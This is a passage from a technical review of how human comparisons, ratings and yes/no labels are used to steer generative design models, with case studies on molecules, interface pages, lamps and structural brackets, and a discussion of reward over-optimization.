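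A second version trains one model on the winners and another on the losers, then guides with the difference between them. It needs no pairs, so accepted and rejected brackets would serve as well. If both models learned their examples perfectly, the difference between their predictions would correspond to

∇ log [P(yes | x_t) / P(no | x_t)],

the gradient of z. This pull doesn't fade, even though yes/no labels are enough to produce it. Using the accepted brackets alone and subtracting the original model would give ∇ log P(yes | x_t), which does fade. The form of feedback makes one kind of pull more natural, then, but the program's designer still has a choice.

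*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) limits the pull in a different way. Its method, Diffusion LAIR, fine-tunes the generator on a group of scored images for each prompt. It converts the scores into shares, subtracts the average share, and penalises large changes, so that every image has a finite target. For brackets A, B and C, the shares are 72, 27 and 1 percent. Subtracting the average of 33 percent leaves +39, −7 and −32 points, so the generator learns to make A more likely and the other two less. Bracket B becomes less likely even though it is sound, because only its score relative to the others matters. The method beat earlier ones on two versions of Stable Diffusion, with scores from a reward model rather than from people.

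Guidance suits a small engineering team better because it needs less data. Jiang and colleagues trained on about 900,000 comparisons, far more than such a team could make. Guidance also lets the engineer switch the preferences off for a customer with different tastes.

### Do comparisons prevent over-optimization?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that the form of feedback changes how the generator is guided, at least during fine-tuning. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the generator makes eight images for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training favours the images with higher scores. Before each update, the program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

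Subtracting the mean of a group's scores and dividing by their standard deviation can turn trivial differences into large ones. Scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. When the reward model scored images one at a time, the generator learned to exploit its quirks. Training with HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and training with UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark pictures, while the scores kept climbing. Pref-GRPO instead uses a model to compare every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate.

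| Reward used in training | Prompt accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP together | 61.8 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rates | 69.5 | 6.52 |

Win rates gave the best results on both measures, and their example images don't have the colour problems. But the aesthetic score rose even for the oversaturated images, so it evidently doesn't detect this kind of over-optimization. The main evidence that win rates prevent it is the example images.

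The experiment also changed the judge along with the form of feedback. UnifiedReward-Think, which compared the pairs, may simply be a better judge than the models that scored single images. The proposed explanation is also incomplete. Pref-GRPO still divides win rates by their standard deviation, so if three nearly identical images win 0, 50 and 100 percent of their comparisons, the results are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Win rates help only if the judge's ranking is more reliable than small differences between single scores.

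Guidance doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so this particular problem wouldn't arise with brackets. Guidance also doesn't use win rates directly, because they have no gradient. A comparison model trained for guidance gives each design a score, and the generator can exploit errors in that score as it can with scores learned from ratings or yes/no labels. Pref-GRPO therefore gives little reason to expect comparisons to protect guided designs from over-optimization.

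### Combining validity and preference

The two kinds of pull do different jobs, and an engineer can use both. Let v be the probability, learned from yes/no labels, that a design is valid, and r a utility learned from comparisons among valid designs. The combined target is

p(x) · v(x) · exp(β·r(x)),

and the program adds both gradients to each denoising step:

μ′ = μ + Σ_t · (∇ log v + β · ∇r).

The validity model guides the generator strongly while an arm is detached. Once the arm meets its bolt, the validity model's influence weakens and most of the guidance comes from the preference model.

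The validity model is needed because a preference model can badly misjudge designs unlike those in its training comparisons. Suppose a bracket D has an elegant outline but an arm that stops short of its bolt. The preference model was trained only on valid brackets, so it scores D on its outline and gives it a utility of 4. Suppose also that v is 0.99 for A and B and 0.02 for C and D.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
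|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only, p · exp(r) | 11% | 4% | 0.2% | 84% |
| Combined, p · v · exp(r) | 66% | 24% | under 0.1% | 10% |
| Stricter on validity, p · v² · exp(r) | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |

When both models have equal strength, one output in ten is still the defective bracket D, because its high utility offsets most of the penalty. Doubling the strength of the validity model almost eliminates D and leaves the preference between A and B unchanged.

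Adding the gradients of two separately trained models assumes that validity and preference are independent in a noisy design. Suppose a noisy design is equally likely to become B or D. The average of v · exp(r) over the two is 1.9, but the average of v times the average of exp(r) is 14.5. The separate models produce the higher value because they combine B's validity with D's elegance, though no finished bracket has both. Kim and colleagues made the same assumption for their two defects and list it as a limitation.

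Scoring the estimated finished design with both models would help, since both scores would at least be for the same bracket. Starting the two models at different times would also help. Kim and colleagues used their support model throughout denoising but their floating-material model only in the later, less noisy steps. An engineer could similarly use the validity model first to establish the connections, then add a preference about outlines or member thickness.

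None of these systems was tested on structures with a yes/no model and a comparison model together, so the engineer would have to find β by trial. The reward model's own score can't guide the choice, because it keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. Instead, the engineer can generate small batches at several values of β and ask colleagues to compare them without knowing which is which. β is high enough when they stop preferring the more strongly guided brackets. If the best value varies a lot between load cases, the engineer can replace exp(β·r) with the chance of beating a good reference bracket, so that the preference model's pull also fades.

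## What happened when designers' comparisons and ratings were used?

In several projects, chemists, designers or ordinary users judged generated designs, and researchers used their answers to steer a generator. The designs included molecules, phone screens, web pages, lamps and load-bearing structures. Most of the projects collected only one form of feedback, so they show what that form can achieve but not whether another would have worked better.

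### Molecules

Like an engineer with a bracket generator, drug researchers have programs that propose far more designs than anyone can make and test. Experienced chemists narrow the list of molecules partly by intuition. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to teach that intuition to a reward model. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis made more than 5,000 comparisons, each time imagining an early search for drug candidates and choosing which of two molecules to follow up. Choung and colleagues kept the question vague so that the chemists would answer quickly, using whatever criteria seemed relevant.

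They avoided ratings because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a reference value and adjust from there. They suspected anchoring had weakened earlier studies in which chemists scored molecules on a scale. One of those studies needed many chemists' scores for each molecule to get a reliable average.

Two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, tested how consistent the choices were. Everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs of molecules, then saw 20 of them again in a different order. Agreement between chemists, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If chemists chose the left and right molecules equally often, these values mean that two chemists would agree on about 70 and 66 percent of pairs. Each chemist's first and second answers agreed more closely, with an average kappa of about 0.6 in both rounds. Unlike some of the specialists in Chinese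 painting, none of the chemists strongly favoured one side of the screen.

After the first round, the chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules had serious flaws. Choung and colleagues then filtered out molecules with known problem features. Agreement among the chemists fell in the next round, perhaps because the filter removed easy choices between a flawed molecule and a sound one, although the number of chemists also differed between the two rounds.

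In the main round, only one chemist saw each pair, and the reward model was trained as if all 35 chemists were a single judge. Using one chemist per pair let the answers cover more molecules, but disagreement between chemists could not show how strong a preference was. After every 1,000 answers, a program looked for new pairs whose predicted score gap was most uncertain, while avoiding too many comparisons between similar groups of molecules.

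The model's accuracy rose steadily as Choung and colleagues collected more comparisons. The area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was about 0.60 with 1,000 comparisons and more than 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when the collection ended. The model's scores correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with standard measures that chemists' software calculates, so the comparisons had captured something that a simple formula would have missed.

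Finally, Choung and colleagues used the score to steer a program that writes molecules as strings of characters. Molecules with favourable scores had a plausible mix of rings and carbon chains, while those with unfavourable scores had long, floppy chains and reactive groups. But when the search pushed scores beyond the range seen in training, about 9 units either side of zero, it produced odd and sometimes invalid molecules. Learning from comparisons evidently didn't prevent over-optimization, and Choung and colleagues recommend stopping the search near the edge of that range.

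The researchers judged the generated molecules by looking at examples. In a stronger test, chemists would have compared molecules generated with and without the score, not knowing which were which.

### Did comparing help the chemists agree?

Choung and colleagues say that their chemists agreed with each other more than chemists in previous studies did. Their study had no second group giving ratings or yes/no labels, so this claim relies on a comparison with studies that used different molecules and asked different questions.

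One of these earlier studies used yes/no choices. Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, asked 19 chemists to select the ones worth developing from about 4,000 small molecular fragments. The strictest chemist accepted 7 percent and the most generous 97 percent. Much of this spread came from how they understood the task. Chemists who said they had picked only the best fragments accepted 13 percent on average, while those who had excluded only the worst accepted 61 percent.

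At least three-quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8 percent of the fragments, judging 7 percent bad and 1 percent good. This fits the idea that yes/no labels work best for clear defects. A comparison would have removed the differences in strictness, but not in taste. For example, two chemists both relied on the arrangement of rings, but one liked fused three-ring structures and the other rejected them.

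The chemists were also poor at explaining their own choices. They listed about eight criteria each, but one or two were usually enough to predict their choices. One chemist didn't mention size, although it predicted that chemist's choices better than anything else. Engineers' written lists of what makes a good bracket might be similarly misleading, which is a reason to learn from judgements of actual designs.

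The evidence on ratings is more favourable than Choung and colleagues' argument suggests. Kutchukian and colleagues cite studies in which chemists' assessments of how drug-like a molecule is had squared correlations of 0.40 to 0.56 with one another. If ratings follow a bell curve and two chemists' ratings have a correlation of r, then converting them into choices between random pairs gives

kappa = (2/π) · arcsin(r).

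For those studies, kappa would be 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.40 for Choung and colleagues' direct comparisons. This shows that chemists can agree reasonably well without comparing molecules side by side, but not that rating is better, because the molecules and the question were different.

### Can a language model replace the chemists?

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025), in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, gave language models 1,000 of Choung and colleagues' pairs and asked them the same question. The models often did no better than random guessing, even though the best model answered almost twice as many questions correctly as the best human expert in the study on a broad set of chemistry questions. Answering chemistry questions well was apparently not enough to predict what these chemists would prefer.

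The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Even the best possible model would score well below 100 percent on this test, because each pair records only one chemist's choice. If every chemist picks the majority's favourite with the same probability, a kappa between 0.32 and 0.40 implies a probability of about 80 percent. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore miss the recorded choice on about one pair in five.

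An engineering team could run the same check with little effort before using a language model to compare brackets. It could have the model judge 100 pairs that colleagues have already compared, including some that several colleagues judged. The team could then measure how often colleagues agree with each other, which limits how closely the model can be expected to match them.

### Comparisons against sketches and edits

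Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, provide the best-controlled test, because the same designers gave several forms of feedback for equal amounts of time. The 21 professional designers worked at a large technology company and had between 2 and more than 30 years' experience. They judged web pages that a language model had written as code, and spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks, in random order:

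- choosing the better of two pages;
- writing comments on a page;
- drawing boxes or points on a page and attaching a comment to each;
- editing a page directly in design software.

Wu and colleagues turned all four kinds of feedback into comparisons. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page as the designer had asked, and the new version counted as better than the original. For edits, the designer's edited version counted as better. Six members of the research team then looked at a sample of these pairs, without knowing where they came from, and picked the page in each pair that they thought was better designed.

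The last column of the table describes what happened when Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of pairs and used it to fine-tune the page generator. The times are the designers' total time divided by the number of pages or pairs they judged.

| Feedback | Number collected | Time for each | Researchers agreed with the designer | Effect on the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better page | 1,063 | 12 s | 49.2% | Slightly worse |
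| Comments | 152 | 87 s | 57.3% | Little or no gain |
| Sketches | 181 | 73 s | 63.6% | Largest improvement |
| Edits | 64 | 207 s | 76.1% | Improvement |

Choosing was by far the fastest task, but the researchers agreed with the designers' choices no more often than chance. The generator trained on those choices finished last of the six tested, below the original. The generator trained on sketches did best, although the designers produced only a sixth as many sketches as choices. The researchers agreed most often with the designers' edits, but there may have been too few edits to benefit fully from that agreement.

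These results are a reason not to collect as many quick comparisons as possible, but they don't show that comparing is a poor way to judge. The designers were choosing between pages of similar quality, because an automatic scorer had already kept only the best 8 of every 32. An edit pairs a page with a version that a professional deliberately improved. If the improvement is worth 1.16 units of utility, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 76 percent of judges will prefer the edited page, even if they are as inconsistent as the judges comparing two unedited pages. Some of the difference in agreement therefore comes from the pairs rather than the judges.

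It would have been useful to have another group choose between pages that differed more, and a further group give ratings or yes/no labels, which Wu and colleagues didn't test. The final ranking of the generators is also somewhat uncertain because it came from only 405 comparisons, all by the same six researchers. With about 135 comparisons for each generator, each win rate has a standard error of around 4 percentage points.

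The gain from sketches carried over to two more language models, which Wu and colleagues improved using the same reward model. The judges preferred the better model's pages to those of GPT-5, one of the strongest models in 2025. The designers made the 181 sketches in less than four hours in total.

The method could also work for brackets. Suppose an engineer fixes bracket C by filling in the few empty cells between its arm and the bolt. The original and repaired brackets differ only in those cells, so the pair shows the reward model roughly where the flaw was, which ordinary labels and comparisons don't. A program could also check the edited bracket's stiffness to catch an edit that looks right but weakens the part.

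### When designers disagree

Wu and colleagues' designers judged different pages, so their results can't separate careless answers from differences in taste. Peng and colleagues' study of phone screens can to some extent, because all 20 people compared the same 600 pairs. Agreement on which screen was better was low, with a kappa of 0.25. It also depended on the type of screen. Two people chose the same version 72 percent of the time for forms, but 54 to 57 percent of the time for login pages, cameras and media players.

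Much of the disagreement seems to have been about taste. Thirteen participants later reviewed the 106 pairs that had split the group most evenly and kept 92.7 percent of their choices. They could see their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them not to change. But their written explanations also showed consistent differences, such as whether they preferred light or dark colours, or simple or more complete layouts.

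Comparisons are supposed to avoid the problem that strict and generous raters use different parts of a scale, but asking how much better one screen was than another brought it back. One person answered "much better" for 0.2 percent of pairs and another for 94 percent. The answers were still informative, since strong preferences matched the majority's choice 78 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for weaker ones.

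*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on these comparisons, used them to train a reward model for each person. Models trained with the strength of preference predicted 60.2 percent of a person's held-out choices, compared with 57.2 percent for models trained without it. A single model trained on everyone's answers, 20 times as many, reached 57.5 percent. A few hundred answers from one person were therefore more useful for predicting that person's taste than thousands from the whole group. But all of these figures are low, since guessing would be right half the time.

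(This paper reports that 600 pairs took about 90 minutes, or 9 seconds each, not the 2.5 to 4 hours given in the later one. Anyone who uses these data to plan a budget should allow for the longer time.)

In Peng and colleagues' test with 12 new users, a language model used each person's written description of their taste to produce 16 candidates per request. Two methods then each picked one candidate. The method that used the person's eight comparisons and the earlier participants' answers won 60 percent of its contests against the alternatives. The other method, an AI judge that relied on the written description, won 51 percent.

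In a separate test on existing screens, the new user's eight comparisons raised the method's accuracy only from 61.1 to 62.1 percent, so they may not give a program more information than a written description does. To measure what those eight comparisons contributed, Peng and colleagues would have needed a third method that used the earlier comparisons but not the new ones.

### Lamps

Liao, Lomas and Yu (2025), in *Enhancing the aesthetic appeal of AI-generated physical product designs through LoRA fine-tuning*, used people's judgements to improve an image generator's lamp designs. The judgements used for training were yes/no votes, though the paper describes them as aesthetic evaluations. People at Delft University of Technology marked each of 405 lamp images "like" or "dislike", once for how desirable the lamp was and once for how attractive it looked. Each image received 5 to 15 votes.

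Liao and colleagues kept the images that more than 70 percent of voters liked, which left 40 for desirability and 34 for appearance. They then fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion separately on each set, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. They needed no reward model because they used the votes only to choose which images the generator should imitate. The share of "like" votes rose from 63.5 to 81.2 percent for desirability and from 61.8 to 84.7 percent for appearance.

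Liao and colleagues turned yes/no labels into a rough grade by collecting several votes per lamp. The grade is unreliable with so few votes. A lamp that 60 percent of people like would pass the 70 percent cut-off about a third of the time with 5 votes, and about a fifth of the time with 15. The generator still improved, perhaps because even an unreliable cut-off raises the average quality of the training images.

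Chance can't easily explain such a large improvement, but the published spread in like rates is implausibly small. The paper reports that the like rates of individual lamps varied by only about 6 percentage points around the average before fine-tuning and 5 points after it. Even if every lamp had received 35 votes, the most that any received, random variation alone should produce a spread of about 8 points before fine-tuning and 6 or 7 after it. The reported significance levels may therefore be unreliable too.

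The study had no control group for the selection. The researchers had already picked the 405 images from about 1,600 for their quality, so fine-tuning on 40 chosen at random from the 405 might have produced part of the gain. They also didn't report how much voters agreed with each other, and they didn't try comparisons.

An earlier experiment used participants' ratings of lamps, from 0 to 100, to test whether rewriting the text prompt helped. The average rating for desirability rose from 58.4 to 67.2, while the rating for ease of 3D printing barely changed. Liao and colleagues later printed several well-liked lamps, one in aluminium, but they didn't measure whether fine-tuning made the designs easier to print. A reward model trained on votes about a bracket's appearance is likewise unlikely to learn anything about manufacture.

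### Designing by repeated choice

In all these projects, people judged designs first and the generator improved later. Preferential Bayesian optimization combines the two steps. The designer picks a favourite from a few options, and the program updates its estimate of the designer's preferences and uses it to choose the next options. The aim is to find one good design for one person, so the estimate needs to be accurate only near the best designs.

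*Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) explains two versions of this method. In Sequential Line, the program picks two designs and lets the user explore the straight line of designs between them. In Sequential Gallery, it shows a grid of designs that vary in two directions. The centre is the best design so far, and one corner is the design that the program ranks as most worth trying. Another corner is the most promising design in a direction perpendicular to the first. The user picks a favourite, and the program builds a new grid around it.

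Choosing one design from a grid gives more information than one ordinary comparison. In a grid of 25, the chosen design beats 24 others, although most of those wins may be obvious. Like other comparisons, the choice doesn't show how good a design must be to be acceptable.

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) first tested the method on mathematical functions that stood in for a user's taste. Searching a grid was much more effective than searching a line, and grids chosen by the program did significantly better than random ones. In a user study, novices adjusted the colours of photographs with the grid and were satisfied with the results. The experiments compared ways of choosing but didn't include a group that rated designs.

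The main obstacle for structures is the number of variables. The study that introduced the line search used at most six, while a TopoDiff bracket has 4,096 cells. An engineer could instead use a gallery to adjust a few generator settings, such as the share of material, minimum member thickness and guidance strength. The 2025 method also uses earlier users' preferences to reduce the number of rounds, much as Peng and colleagues did for phone screens.

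### Structures

Research on topology optimization often mentions designers' preferences, but these are usually not judgements of finished designs. In *Designer preference-driven topology optimization using a human-in-the-loop neural network* (Tian, Qian and Yang, 2026), a designer controls where material goes by setting an interaction parameter and using masks, which mark out regions of the structure. A neural network then balances these preferences against stiffness. In numerical experiments, the method improved the structures' appearance, stress performance and resistance to buckling. Unlike someone choosing the better of two finished brackets, the designer has to know in advance what the structure should look like.

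Feng, Caremel and Kawahara (2026), in *TopoStyle*, built a drawing tool around TopoDiff. Users draw the loads and supports directly on a part and can use a mask to restrict the optimization to a chosen region. On the hardest of three test tasks, the average compliance was 238 without a mask and 187 with one, compared with 145 for a conventional solver. The generated structures also used more material than the solver's. Feng and colleagues assessed the tool's convenience by adding up standard times for mouse movements and key presses. This estimates how long the tool takes to operate but doesn't measure whether people prefer the structures it produces.

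Ratings have had a small role. *TO-Agents* describes an earlier method called SP-BESO, which generates varied structures. The designer scores them and adds sketches, and the method converts both into weights for the next round of optimization. This is similar to using a rating-based reward model, but the scores steer the designer's current project and don't train a model for future load cases. In *TO-Agents* itself, an AI judge gives the ratings.

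Kim and colleagues' system is the closest match to the bracket example, but it learns from yes/no labels. One reason to keep such labels is that methods based on comparisons often struggle to rank flawed outputs. *CAD-Judge* (2025) uses yes/no labels for this reason to train a *text-to-CAD* system, which produces computer-aided design models from written descriptions. Choung and colleagues' chemists had the same difficulty with their "plague vs. cholera" pairs.

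Existing design tools could supply comparisons without extra judgements from designers. The review in *TO-Agents* also describes HiTop, which lets an engineer select part of a structure and thicken, merge or remove its members. Each change creates a before and an after version for the same load case, like the edited web pages in Wu and colleagues' study. If the engineer keeps the change, the program could save the two versions as a comparison for training a reward model.
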